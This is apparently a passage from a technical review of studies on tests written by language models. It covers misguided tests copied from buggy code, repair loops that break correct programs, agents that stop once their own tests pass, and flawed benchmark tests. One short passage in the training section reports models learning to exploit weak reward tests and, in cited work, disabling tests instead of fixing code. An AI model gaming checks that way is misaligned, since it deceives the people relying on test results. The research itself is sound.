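|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

Every loss in the table is statistically significant, but two of GPT-4.1-mini's figures may be misprints. Konstantinou and colleagues report average losses of 11.7 points for the conversation and 13.4 for chain-of-thought. These averages fit the other rows if GPT-4.1-mini lost 12.7 and 20.8 points, respectively.

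Once the prompt included the code, adding the task description made little difference. Test suites written from both the task and the code detected only 1.9 points more faults than suites written from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. The models apparently relied mostly on the code, even when the prompt also included the task.

Vague task descriptions don't explain the result either. The researchers repeated the experiment on MBPP with three sets of weakened descriptions. Tests written from these descriptions alone still had a fault detection rate 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than tests written with the code in view.

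The 25% and 14% rates are for faults chosen because they were hard to expose, so the rates for typical faults would probably be higher. The experiment also included no correct programs, so it can't show how seeing the code changes the false-reject rate.

### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs, regardless of the test's expected output. It detects the fault only if the faulty program fails the test and the reference solution passes.

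In the run-length task, every test that uses [1,2,2,3] triggers the `<=` fault, but only a test that expects 2 detects it. If the model mistakenly writes 3 as the expected value, the faulty program and a correct one both fail, so the test does not distinguish them.

Suites written from the task alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates, so their inputs don't explain their success. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that these suites had better expected outputs, but did not check this directly. Neither line coverage nor the number of tests explains the difference. Coverage was mostly above 95% in every condition except the code alone, and Claude Haiku 4.5 detected more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the task alone than with the 7,789 it wrote using chain-of-verification.

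In other experiments too, triggering a fault was often not enough to detect it. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs known to trigger faults in generated code and a description of the intended behaviour, but the resulting test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults.

A detection rate sets only an upper limit on the false-accept rate, *m*. A wrong program fails a suite that detects its fault, but it may also fail because of a test that a correct program would fail. For the programs in this experiment, *m* was therefore at most about 75% when the models saw only the task and 86% when they wrote the tests after the code.

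### Tests from buggy and fixed versions of the same code

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often models write tests that expect the code's faulty behaviour. As in their study of coverage and mutation scores, 11 models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, once from the buggy version and once from the fixed one. The researchers ran all the tests on both versions.

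A test counts as "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and "effective" if it does the reverse. One bug was in a method that compares the contents of two text objects. The method wrongly reported that "abc" differed from the same three letters stored in another type of object, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring that wrong answer.

| Version in the prompt | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
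|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Both percentages are small because most tests give the same result on the two versions. Among tests that passed on the buggy code, about 94% also passed on the fixed code. Misguided tests outnumbered effective ones when the models saw the buggy code, whereas there were about 18 effective tests for every misguided one when they saw the fixed code. In practice nobody has the fixed version before finding the bug, so the second row mainly shows how much seeing the buggy code worsened the tests.

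Buggy code in the prompt misled reasoning models more often than other models (4.61% of their tests were misguided, compared with 2.94%). With fixed code, reasoning models also wrote a slightly larger share of effective tests (8.99% compared with 7.96%). Across the 13 sets of results, models with a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code tended to have a larger share of effective tests from fixed code (a correlation of 0.72). Skill at working out what code returns may explain both results, because a model can apply it whether the code is right or wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues found no clear disadvantage for reasoning models, but they tested only two.

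Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the code changes how likely a model is to write a given test. They asked three open models to score existing tests with either version of the code in the prompt. For a test *T* made up of tokens (pieces of text) *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and code *C*, the score is

$$S(T,C)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\log P(t_i \mid C,t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

The score is the average log probability per token, so a higher score means the model is more likely to write the test. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, misguided tests averaged −1.21 after the buggy code and −1.31 after the fixed code, while effective tests averaged −1.30 after the buggy code and −1.23 after the fixed code. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 0.10 per token makes a 100-token test about 22,000 times as likely. The other two scorers gave the same pattern, and each scored only tests by other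 companies' models.

Adding a description of the method made little difference while the buggy code remained in the prompt. When a model first described what the method was for and then saw both the description and the code, 3.80% of its tests were misguided and 3.17% were effective, almost the same as with the code alone. When the description replaced the code, the misguided share fell to 2.69% and the effective share rose to 4.50%. This may explain why summarising the code first did not help in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, where the model could still see the code.

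A description written from the code can still repeat the code's bug, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out. Zhao and colleagues told two models to look for mistakes in code before describing it, then had two people read 318 descriptions from each model. The bug remained in 48 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 66 of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's. Of the methods for which each model then wrote misguided tests, more than half had one of these faulty descriptions.

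### Why correct code can help

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the tests models wrote when given correct code, faulty code or the task alone. The study used 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The table averages the results over the three benchmarks. The last column shows the share of faulty programs that the models' valid tests caught. These are the same programs that the models saw in the third row.

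| What the model saw | Valid tests | Suites with only valid tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 72% | 48% | 69% |
| Task and correct code | 74% | 45% | 78% |
| Task and faulty code | 47% | 27% | 63% |

When the models saw correct code before writing tests, their tests caught 9 percentage points more of the faulty programs, but the share of valid tests barely changed. Seeing faulty code lowered that share by 25 points. Seeing correct code did not make whole test suites more reliable either, so it did not reduce false rejects for these models.

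Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit on AtCoder problems when they put a correct human solution in the prompt. The models' test inputs then caught every known wrong submission on more of the problems, especially at the difficult levels E and F. Human explanations of how to solve the problem did not significantly improve the results. Code shows details that an explanation may leave out, such as a special case for an empty list or a loop that could become slow, and each of these suggests an input to try.

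In that experiment, the official solution computed all the expected outputs, so the models could not copy wrong answers from the code. Even faulty code can suggest useful inputs, because its branches and loops show which cases to test. But if the model also takes the expected output from faulty code, the code's mistake becomes the test's expected answer.

The formula for a single test shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. In the earlier example, the wrong program passed 82% of the tests. Suppose that seeing the code raises the trigger probability from 20% to 30% and lowers the share of wrong expected outputs on other inputs from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that when an input triggers the fault, the expected output matches the program's answer 90% of the time instead of 50%. The program then passes 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 93.5%, of the tests, even though the inputs trigger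 the fault more often.

### Is a model's own code more misleading?

Huang and colleagues also measured how much the share of valid tests fell when faulty code replaced correct code in the prompt. It fell by an average of 17.1 points when the code came from people or other models and 8.5 points when the model had written the code itself, so the models seemed less easily misled by their own mistakes.

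The individual results vary too much to give this average much weight. The drop was larger with the model's own code in 12 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark, including 6 of the 11 on HumanEval. Llama 3 had a drop of 76 points on HumanEval with outside code. Without Llama 3, the HumanEval averages reverse, to 3.9 points for outside code and 5.3 for the model's own. Some drops were negative, which would mean that faulty code led to more valid tests than correct code did.

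Zhao and colleagues criticise a different measure in the same paper. That measure counts every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the code misled the model, although most such tests also pass on correct code. Their criticism does not affect the comparison between the model's own code and outside code, because that comparison uses the share of tests that pass on correct code.

Even if the smaller drop is real, it doesn't mean that tests of a model's own code are more reliable. A model that misreads a task may write the same wrong tests whether or not it sees its faulty program, so seeing the program is less likely to make them worse. Someone else's program is more likely to contain a mistake that the model hadn't already made.

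*Self-Correction Bench* (2025), by contrast, found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but do correct the same errors when the prompt presents them as someone else's. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%, though the tests mostly used mathematical reasoning. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was also more likely to accept its own programs as correct than those written by QwQ-32B.

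*Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that reviewing work in a new session might avoid the blind spot, because the model would treat the work as outside material. But in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, a new session made little difference to test writing while the code remained visible. Detection fell by an average of 13.2 points when the task and the code appeared in a new session, and by 11.7 when the code appeared as the model's own reply. The paper does not make clear whether each model received its own faulty programs or a shared set, so this comparison tests how the prompt presents the code more than who wrote it.

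### Regression tests that keep a fault in place

Developers often save generated tests and rerun them after every change to a project, so a flawed test can outlast the conversation that produced it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* followed such tests through the histories of the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

The researchers took 145 pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project) and made 60,780 small alterations to the changed code. They kept the altered versions that passed the project's existing tests but failed at least one model-written test that the original passed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests from the altered code without seeing the original. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the altered code and ran the lines changed by the pull request.

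| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misguided tests | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Effective tests | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Tests that passed on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Tests that failed on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Misguided tests that still accepted the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Misguided tests whose fault a developer's test later exposed | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

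Misguided tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as effective ones, a much larger imbalance than Zhao and colleagues found with buggy Java code. Exposure to the code is only part of the reason. The procedure also called for tests that passed on the faulty program, which a test that reveals the fault cannot do. The table includes effective tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which an ordinary tool would have discarded.

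In one SciPy example, the alteration reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a normal call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error. Between 37% and 57% of the misguided tests expected an error in this way, but misguided tests still outnumbered effective ones when the researchers excluded these.

The researchers inserted each fault into later versions of the project and reran its misguided test to see whether the test would still accept the fault. They followed 2,480 fault-test pairs through up to 49 later pull requests. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, because later changes made the faulty code crash. Nearly all the other pairs that dropped out did so because developers had rewritten the code that the fault altered.

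This persistence is partly due to the design, since neither the test nor the inserted fault changes between versions. The developers' own tests are a more informative check, and they exposed fewer than 8% of the faults in Qiskit and pandas. However, the faults are artificial, and the researchers chose ones that the existing tests had already missed. One fairly small model wrote all the generated tests. The rates may therefore differ for real bugs and stronger models.

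Faults can also accumulate when a project accepts one misguided test after another. In simulations with up to 24 faults in the same code, the other faults almost never caused a misguided test to detect the fault it had missed. At the end of the simulations, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that required the wrong behaviour. If a developer fixes one of these faults, that test will change from a false accept to a false reject because it will fail on the corrected code.

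## Code repaired or chosen by its own tests

Many systems use generated tests to improve code as well as to judge it. A system may generate several programs and return one that passes, or have the model rewrite a program until it passes. Either method raises the pass rate on those tests. True accuracy may rise too, but often by less, and sometimes it falls.

### Picking a program that passes

Suppose each program a model writes is correct with probability 0.1. Correct programs always pass the model's tests, and wrong ones pass with probability 0.3. A single program then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. If the model writes ten programs, the chance that at least one passes is

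$$1-(1-0.37)^{10} \approx 0.99$$

But the chance that a passing program is correct is 0.10/0.37, or 27%, however many programs the model writes.

| Programs per problem | Problems with a passing program | Problems with a correct final program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| 3 | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| 10 | 99% | 27% | 72 points |

Selection raises true accuracy here from 10% to 27%, but the gap grows because almost every problem now ends with a program that passes the model's own tests. A set of ten programs includes a correct one 65% of the time, so the system often returns a wrong program when a correct one was available.

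This calculation assumes that the ten programs are independent and that the probabilities are the same for every problem. In practice, one model's programs tend to fail on the same problems. In the extreme case, the model always solves 10% of the problems and never solves the rest. Selection then leaves true accuracy at 10%, but the pass rate still reaches 97%.

The gap also depends on how false passes are distributed across test suites. Suppose 30% of suites accept every program and the other 70% catch every wrong one. A wrong program still passes 30% of the time on average, but with ten programs per problem, the pass rate is 76% and true accuracy is 49%. The gap stays at 27 points because extra attempts never get a wrong program past a suite that catches them all. More attempts widen the gap only when each new wrong program has another chance of passing.

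Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on accuracy when programs are selected with human-written tests. They selected programs with HumanEval's original tests and checked them with the larger HumanEval+ suites. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than some weaker models' passing programs, so those models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. They left open whether model-written tests would give the same result.

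They also subtracted a penalty for the harm done by each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often five or fewer, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts are usually harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. In the example above, returning passing programs does more harm than good once the penalty for a wrong program exceeds 37% of the value of a correct one.

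### Agreement between programs and tests

A system can also look for agreement instead of returning the first program that passes. CodeT, published in 2023, was an influential early method. As Taherkhani and colleagues describe it, CodeT runs every program on every generated test and groups the programs that pass the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks the final program from the highest-scoring group.

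In the run-length task, suppose four of ten programs correctly use `<` and six use `<=`. The model also writes ten tests, and in five of them a tie changes the answer. If every expected output is right, the correct group scores 4 × 10 = 40 and the faulty group scores 6 × 5 = 30. If the expected outputs in two of those five tests reflect the same misreading as the faulty programs, the correct group scores 4 × 8 = 32 and the faulty group scores 6 × 7 = 42, so CodeT returns a faulty program.

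Agreement therefore helps when correct programs behave alike and wrong ones fail in different ways. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this pattern without generated tests. Grouping ten programs per problem by behaviour raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. The paper also warns that a model can make the same mistake in many programs.

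*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a different problem, which is that correct programs may disagree with each other when a task has several right answers. If 60% of the programs are correct but split evenly among six valid answers, each answer gets only 10% of the vote, and a mistake shared by 20% of the programs wins.

In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the influence of wrong tests. Judging programs by tests and tests by programs is circular, so they set aside one test at a time and ranked the programs by the remaining tests. They gave the set-aside test more weight if its passes and failures fit that ranking. This should work well against isolated errors. But if most of the tests that reach a fault share the misreading behind it, the ranking will favour faulty programs and the correct tests will look unreliable.

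*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of selecting a program, using ten programs and ten test suites per task. On quantum-programming tasks, a randomly chosen program by GPT-OSS-120B was correct 42.0% of the time. CodeT raised this to 51.3%, and choosing the program that passed the largest share of tests raised it to 54.1%. This last method gives credit for partial passes, so one wrong test does not rule out a correct program. On BigCodeBench-Hard, CodeT raised the same model's accuracy only from 37.2% to 37.3%.

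### How a repair loop can break correct code

Repair uses the test results to change a program instead of choosing among several. A typical loop has four steps:

1. The model reads the task and writes a program and a set of tests.
2. A script runs the program on the tests. If it passes them all, the loop ends.
3. If a test fails, the script tells the model. It may report only the failure, or also give the input, the expected output and the program's actual output.
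4. The model rewrites the program, and the script runs the tests again.

If a wrong program passes the model's own tests, the repair loop ends and the fault remains. If it fails, the model can try to fix it. But a correct program can also fail because a test is wrong, and the model then has to identify the test as the problem.

Repairing a program to pass the model's own tests can raise its pass rate while making it less accurate. For example, a program that correctly finds the length of the longest strictly increasing run returns 2 for [1,2,2,3]. If the model's test wrongly expects 4, changing `<` to `<=` makes the test pass, and the repair loop stops with a wrong program.

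Let *f* be the chance that the model fixes a wrong program that failed, and *b* the chance that it breaks a correct program that failed. With true accuracy *a*, false-reject rate *r* and false-accept rate *m*, one round of repair changes true accuracy by

$$(1-a)(1-m)f - arb$$

The first term is the gain from fixing wrong programs and the second is the loss from breaking correct ones. Repair is therefore most likely to do harm on easy problems, where most programs are already correct.

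Reflexion, a repair system from 2023, had the model write a comment on each failure to guide its next attempt. In the self-debugging study, Chen, Tao and colleagues object that Reflexion's evaluation checked programs against the hidden official tests before repairing them. This check can stop the repair loop from changing correct programs that fail faulty tests, so the reported gains may be larger than the loop could achieve without it.

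Chen, Tao and colleagues measured repair without this protection. Each of four models wrote ten tests per problem from the description alone and could revise its program twice. The table shows the share of correct programs before and after the two rounds of revision. For the results in the last column, the model saw variable values as the program ran, but no expected outputs or pass/fail results.

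| Model and problem set | First attempt | Told only of the failure | Shown the failing test | Shown the program's execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 87.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval+ | 89.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval+ | 73.8% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ | 81.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 46.0% | 49.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
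| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LiveCodeBench | 55.8% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, LiveCodeBench | 30.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 35.8% | 34.7% | 32.0% | 36.4% |

On HumanEval+, feedback from self-written tests lowered every model's score, and showing the failing test usually lowered it more than reporting only that a test had failed. When the models received the benchmark's own tests and full details of each failure, their scores rose by 2.4 to 7.9 points, so they could repair code when the tests were right.

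On HumanEval+, about 90% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right, but only 59% of its test suites were free of errors. Of the 71 programs that failed these suites in the first round, 55 were correct. After one round of repair in which GPT-4o saw the failing tests, it had six fewer correct programs. Since it had only 16 wrong programs to fix, it must have broken between 6 and 22 of the 55 correct ones, so most of them stayed correct despite the faulty tests.

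LiveCodeBench was harder, so more of the programs that failed their own tests were actually wrong. Of GPT-4o's programs, 52% were wrong and failed, while 32% were correct but failed. This explains why repair helped GPT-4o on these problems, though it didn't help the other three models. Showing the models how the program executed raised all four scores on LiveCodeBench, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and half a point is about two of the 450 problems.

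### Repairs that fit only the test

The same thing happens in real software projects. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had a model write a patch and a test for each of 449 reported bugs or requested features in Python projects. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one for up to 15 rounds.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests at the first attempt, but 50 of them failed the project's hidden tests. After repair, another 22 patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Repair therefore raised the share of patches that passed the generated tests but failed the hidden ones from 21.8% to 25.5%.

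The net gain from repair was only five tasks, because one of the eight successes already had a correct patch before the repair and two other correct patches became wrong. The pass rate on generated tests rose by 4.9 points, while the share of tasks solved rose by only 1.1 points.

One repair changed how Django's administration pages display JSON data. The generated test checked an ordinary value, and the revised patch converted the value directly to JSON text. The patch passed this test, but a hidden test also covered a value that JSON can't represent, and for that value the patch displayed an empty-value placeholder instead.

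Withholding the test's contents barely helped. When Claude was told only whether the test had passed, 13 of the 18 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. The models also rarely changed the test. In 18 of Claude's 22 apparent successes with the test visible, it had changed only the code.

### When feedback from self-written tests helps

Some models do improve with their own tests. Menet and colleagues ran ten rounds of repair with Qwen3-235B, which could revise both its code and its tests. They compared this with giving the model the official tests.

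| Tasks | Correct in the first round | After ten rounds with its own tests | After ten rounds with official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 33.4% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| Quantum programming | 53.0% | 56.2% | 72.3% |
| LeetCode | 24.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The scores in the last column are inflated because the model was given the same tests that were used to score it. Even so, the model's own tests helped as much as the official ones on LeetCode, but they didn't help on BigCodeBench-Hard.

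Menet and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the task into what a model can learn by running code and what it can't. Running code shows how a library behaves or where a program crashes, but not what the user meant by an ambiguous description. Their theory treats the model as if it chose each new program with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. For *T* rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible result is then at most

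$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_T}{T}}+\Delta$$

β depends on the number of possible choices, and Γ measures how uncertain the model is about the results of running the code. If Γ levels off, the first term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Δ is the part that no amount of running code can remove. The researchers estimate it from the difference between the last two columns of the table, which is about 31 points for BigCodeBench-Hard, 16 for quantum programming and zero for LeetCode.

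LeetCode descriptions usually include worked examples, which can correct a model's misreading of the problem before it writes the tests. When the researchers added test descriptions and examples to the quantum-programming tasks, the gain from repair rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. But these additions summarised the official tests, so they may have given the model more information than an ordinary clear description would. The first-round LeetCode score is also unusually low, since GPT-OSS-120B solved 69% of the problems without repair. Many of Qwen3's early failures may have been simple errors that almost any test would reveal.

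Even when the task description is clear, a model gains little from its own tests if they are poor. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved with official tests but gained almost nothing from their own. The estimated Δ therefore reflects the quality of a model's tests as well as the ambiguity of the task. Menet and colleagues describe the theory as a simplified picture of model behaviour, so the formula explains the pattern better than it predicts particular scores.

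Tests can be useful even when most of them are wrong. In *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a detailed specification for each software task, then a patch and ten test scripts. If the patch failed any script, the system revised the specification and the tests, for up to four rounds. It then returned the patch whose specification had the best test score.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, this system solved 37%, 46% and 21% of the tasks in three samples of 100 tasks each, compared with 28%, 35% and 11% for the best competing system on each sample. But only 46%, 37% and 31% of the test scripts were correct at the end. When the researchers replaced the test runs with a model's assessment of the specification, the share of solved tasks fell to 26%, 34% and 14%.

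Ranking probably explains much of this result. A wrong test that rejects every patch does not change which patch scores highest, so a few good tests can still identify the better one. The tests also improved over the rounds, whereas a loop that never revises its first suite retains the mistakes in it. The detailed specifications also contributed, so testing accounts for only part of the advantage over other systems.

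### Agents that submit once their tests pass

Coding agents write, test and repair code, and usually decide for themselves when the work is finished. Cuadron and Gupta examined what happens when nobody checks that decision. They used 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent received each request in a new conversation and worked on the code left from the previous request.

The ten agents completed 66% to 84% of the requests in these chains. On average, only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed all the hidden tests, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of chains had no missed request or broken test. Small failure rates add up over a long chain. If each of 20 requests had an independent 95% chance of success, all of them would succeed only 36% of the time.

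A passing local run barely lowered the chance that an agent would miss a request. Of all misses, 59% followed a passing local run, and the share was between 47% and 77% for every agent. Testing may still have helped, because agents could use earlier runs to find and fix mistakes before submitting.

Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gap to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the request asked for. Writing the tests in the same conversation as the code probably makes this worse. The most common first failure was that the agent broke something that already worked, usually a feature it had built for an earlier request. Tests of a new feature can easily miss this kind of failure. A model assigned the causes of failure, so the exact share of each is uncertain.

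An unnoticed mistake also made later requests more likely to fail. In an experiment with five models, 22% to 30% of requests failed right after such a mistake, compared with 4% to 17% when the existing code was correct. Some of the requests that followed a mistake were harder in themselves, so for three of the models the researchers tried the same requests on the developers' correct code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower, though the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

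Telling a model only "verification failed" and giving it one chance to repair the code raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. When the researchers wrongly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. However, these messages didn't include wrong expected outputs, which usually did the most harm in the self-debugging study.

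### Does writing tests help agents solve more tasks?

Chen, Peng and colleagues studied the tests that agents wrote while working on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the effect of asking for tests. On the tasks it solved and wrote test files for, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that print values and only five assertions. Across the five models in this part of the study, 52% to 60% of assertions required an exact value. Such an assertion can reject correct code if the agent has misunderstood the task.

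Models that wrote test files more often did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. To study the effect more directly, the researchers changed the prompts for four models.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write new test files | 359 | 359 |
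| Gemini 3 Pro | write new test files | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | do not write new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | do not write new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 began writing test files on 466 more tasks, but it solved 27 new tasks and failed 27 that it had solved before. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write test files.

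The results don't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. All four models could still run the project's existing tests or check their code in other ways, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general. Each model ran only once per task and prompt, and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the agent software.

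### Training on self-written tests

Developers can also use a model's own tests to train it, either by rewarding programs that pass or by keeping those programs as training examples. In the ten-program example, 73% of the passing programs are wrong, so training would mostly reinforce mistakes.

The self-debugging data give a more favourable picture of what such a filter would keep. On LiveCodeBench, 46% of GPT-4o's first programs were correct, compared with 86% of those that passed its own tests. The tests also rejected 70% of the correct programs. A training set built this way would be small and fairly accurate, and probably weighted towards easy problems, where the model's tests are more often right. These figures do not show how a model trained on that data would perform.

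Training can also change how often wrong programs pass. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests used to reward it, though they did not train a model to check this. Ahmed and colleagues raise the same concern about CURE, a method that trains one model to write both code and tests. They also cite earlier work in which a model learned to disable tests instead of improving its code.

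*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write tests and checks them against a known correct solution during training. This check can prevent the model from being rewarded for tests with wrong expected outputs, but it requires training tasks that someone has already solved.

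## What this means for benchmarks with generated tests

Many benchmarks use reference-output tests whose inputs come from a model or from generators the model wrote. These tests avoid shared errors but can still miss faults. How much that matters depends on what people conclude from the scores.

### Accuracy, rankings and change over time

A benchmark score may support a claim about how often a model's code is correct, which of two models is better, or how much models have improved. Each claim depends on a different condition on the false-accept rate *m*.

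A claim about absolute accuracy needs a small *m*, the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests. If every correct program passes, the pass rate exceeds the true accuracy *a* by (1 − *a*)*m*. To keep that error within 2 points, *m* must be 5% or less for a model that is right 60% of the time, but it can be as high as 40% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

Rankings can still be correct when *m* is large, if it is about the same for every model. If the tests miss more of one model's mistakes than another's, the weaker model can rank higher, especially when the scores are close.

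A benchmark can measure improvement only if *m*, the share of incorrect solutions that pass its tests, stays the same over time. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and *m* stays at 20%, the score rises from 52% to 76%, which understates the 30-point gain by 6 points. If *m* rises from 5% to 30% because the newer model's mistakes are subtler, the score rises from 43% to 79%, which overstates the gain by 6 points. Replacing the problems or changing how the tests are made can also change *m*, even if the models don't change.

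### Two early audits

AlphaCode's developers estimated in 2022 that 62% of the programs their contest tests accepted were wrong, and that extra tests and filtering cut this to 4%. For each of several datasets, they picked 50 problems that a small version of their model had apparently solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand. Their estimates for two existing benchmarks, APPS and HumanEval, were 60% and 30%.

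The developers made the extra tests by changing existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 correct solutions agreed. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204. The 4% figure represents two programs out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%. When programs that were correct but too slow also counted as errors, the share was still 46%.

These percentages are for programs that passed after many attempts. The model made up to a million attempts per contest problem, 10,000 per APPS problem and 200 per HumanEval problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass the tests. An evaluation with one attempt per problem would probably accept a smaller share of wrong programs.

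A year later, Liu and colleagues made HumanEval+ by enlarging HumanEval's test suites about 80-fold. Later papers give different figures for how much scores fell. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, mention drops of up to 8%, while Ma and colleagues give 15%. The drop depends on which models are tested and what mistakes they make, so there may be no single figure.

The number of tests mattered less than which tests they were. Liu and colleagues selected a version of HumanEval+ that was 47 times smaller and about as effective. It had less than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval.

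### How LiveCodeBench gets its tests

LiveCodeBench takes new problems from programming contests so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The 2024 version had 511 problems. For the 267 from AtCoder, Jain and colleagues used the official tests. LeetCode keeps its tests private, so for its 235 problems GPT-4-Turbo wrote programs that generate inputs, and correct solutions by LeetCode users served as references. The other nine problems came from Codeforces and used generators made partly by hand. An overall LiveCodeBench score therefore combines results from official and generated tests.

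For each LeetCode problem, the researchers built two random input generators and four adversarial ones, designed to produce inputs likely to break a program. They kept at most 100 inputs per problem, and the LeetCode problems had 19 tests on average.

The worked examples in the two prompts show why a suite needs both types of generator. The random example produces 45 lists:

- 15 lists of up to 10 numbers below 1,000
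- 15 lists of up to 1,000 numbers below a million
- 15 lists of up to 100,000 numbers below a billion

If these lists were inputs for the run-length task, the chance that any of them had two equal neighbours would be less than 8%, so the program with `<=` would almost certainly pass. In one of the adversarial examples, every number in the list is the same. The faulty program returns 10 instead of 1 on a list of ten equal numbers.

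Jain and colleagues also took some failing tests from LeetCode's judge, which runs the site's hidden tests, but only for some of the more recent problems.

### Re-judging programs that LiveCodeBench accepted

In 2025, Ma and colleagues submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, whose judge rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Ma and colleagues don't say how many solutions they submitted, so the precision of these percentages is unknown. Some rejections may also reflect stricter time limits rather than wrong answers.

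The 40% is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which is not the same as the false-accept rate *m*. The same share can come from very different values of *m*:

| Pass rate on hard problems | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | True accuracy | Wrong programs that pass (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 18% | 15% |
| 80% | 40% | 48% | 62% |

In the first row, the tests catch 85% of the wrong programs, but 40% of the accepted programs are still wrong because the model writes so few correct ones. The pass rate is 12 points too high in the first row and 32 in the second.

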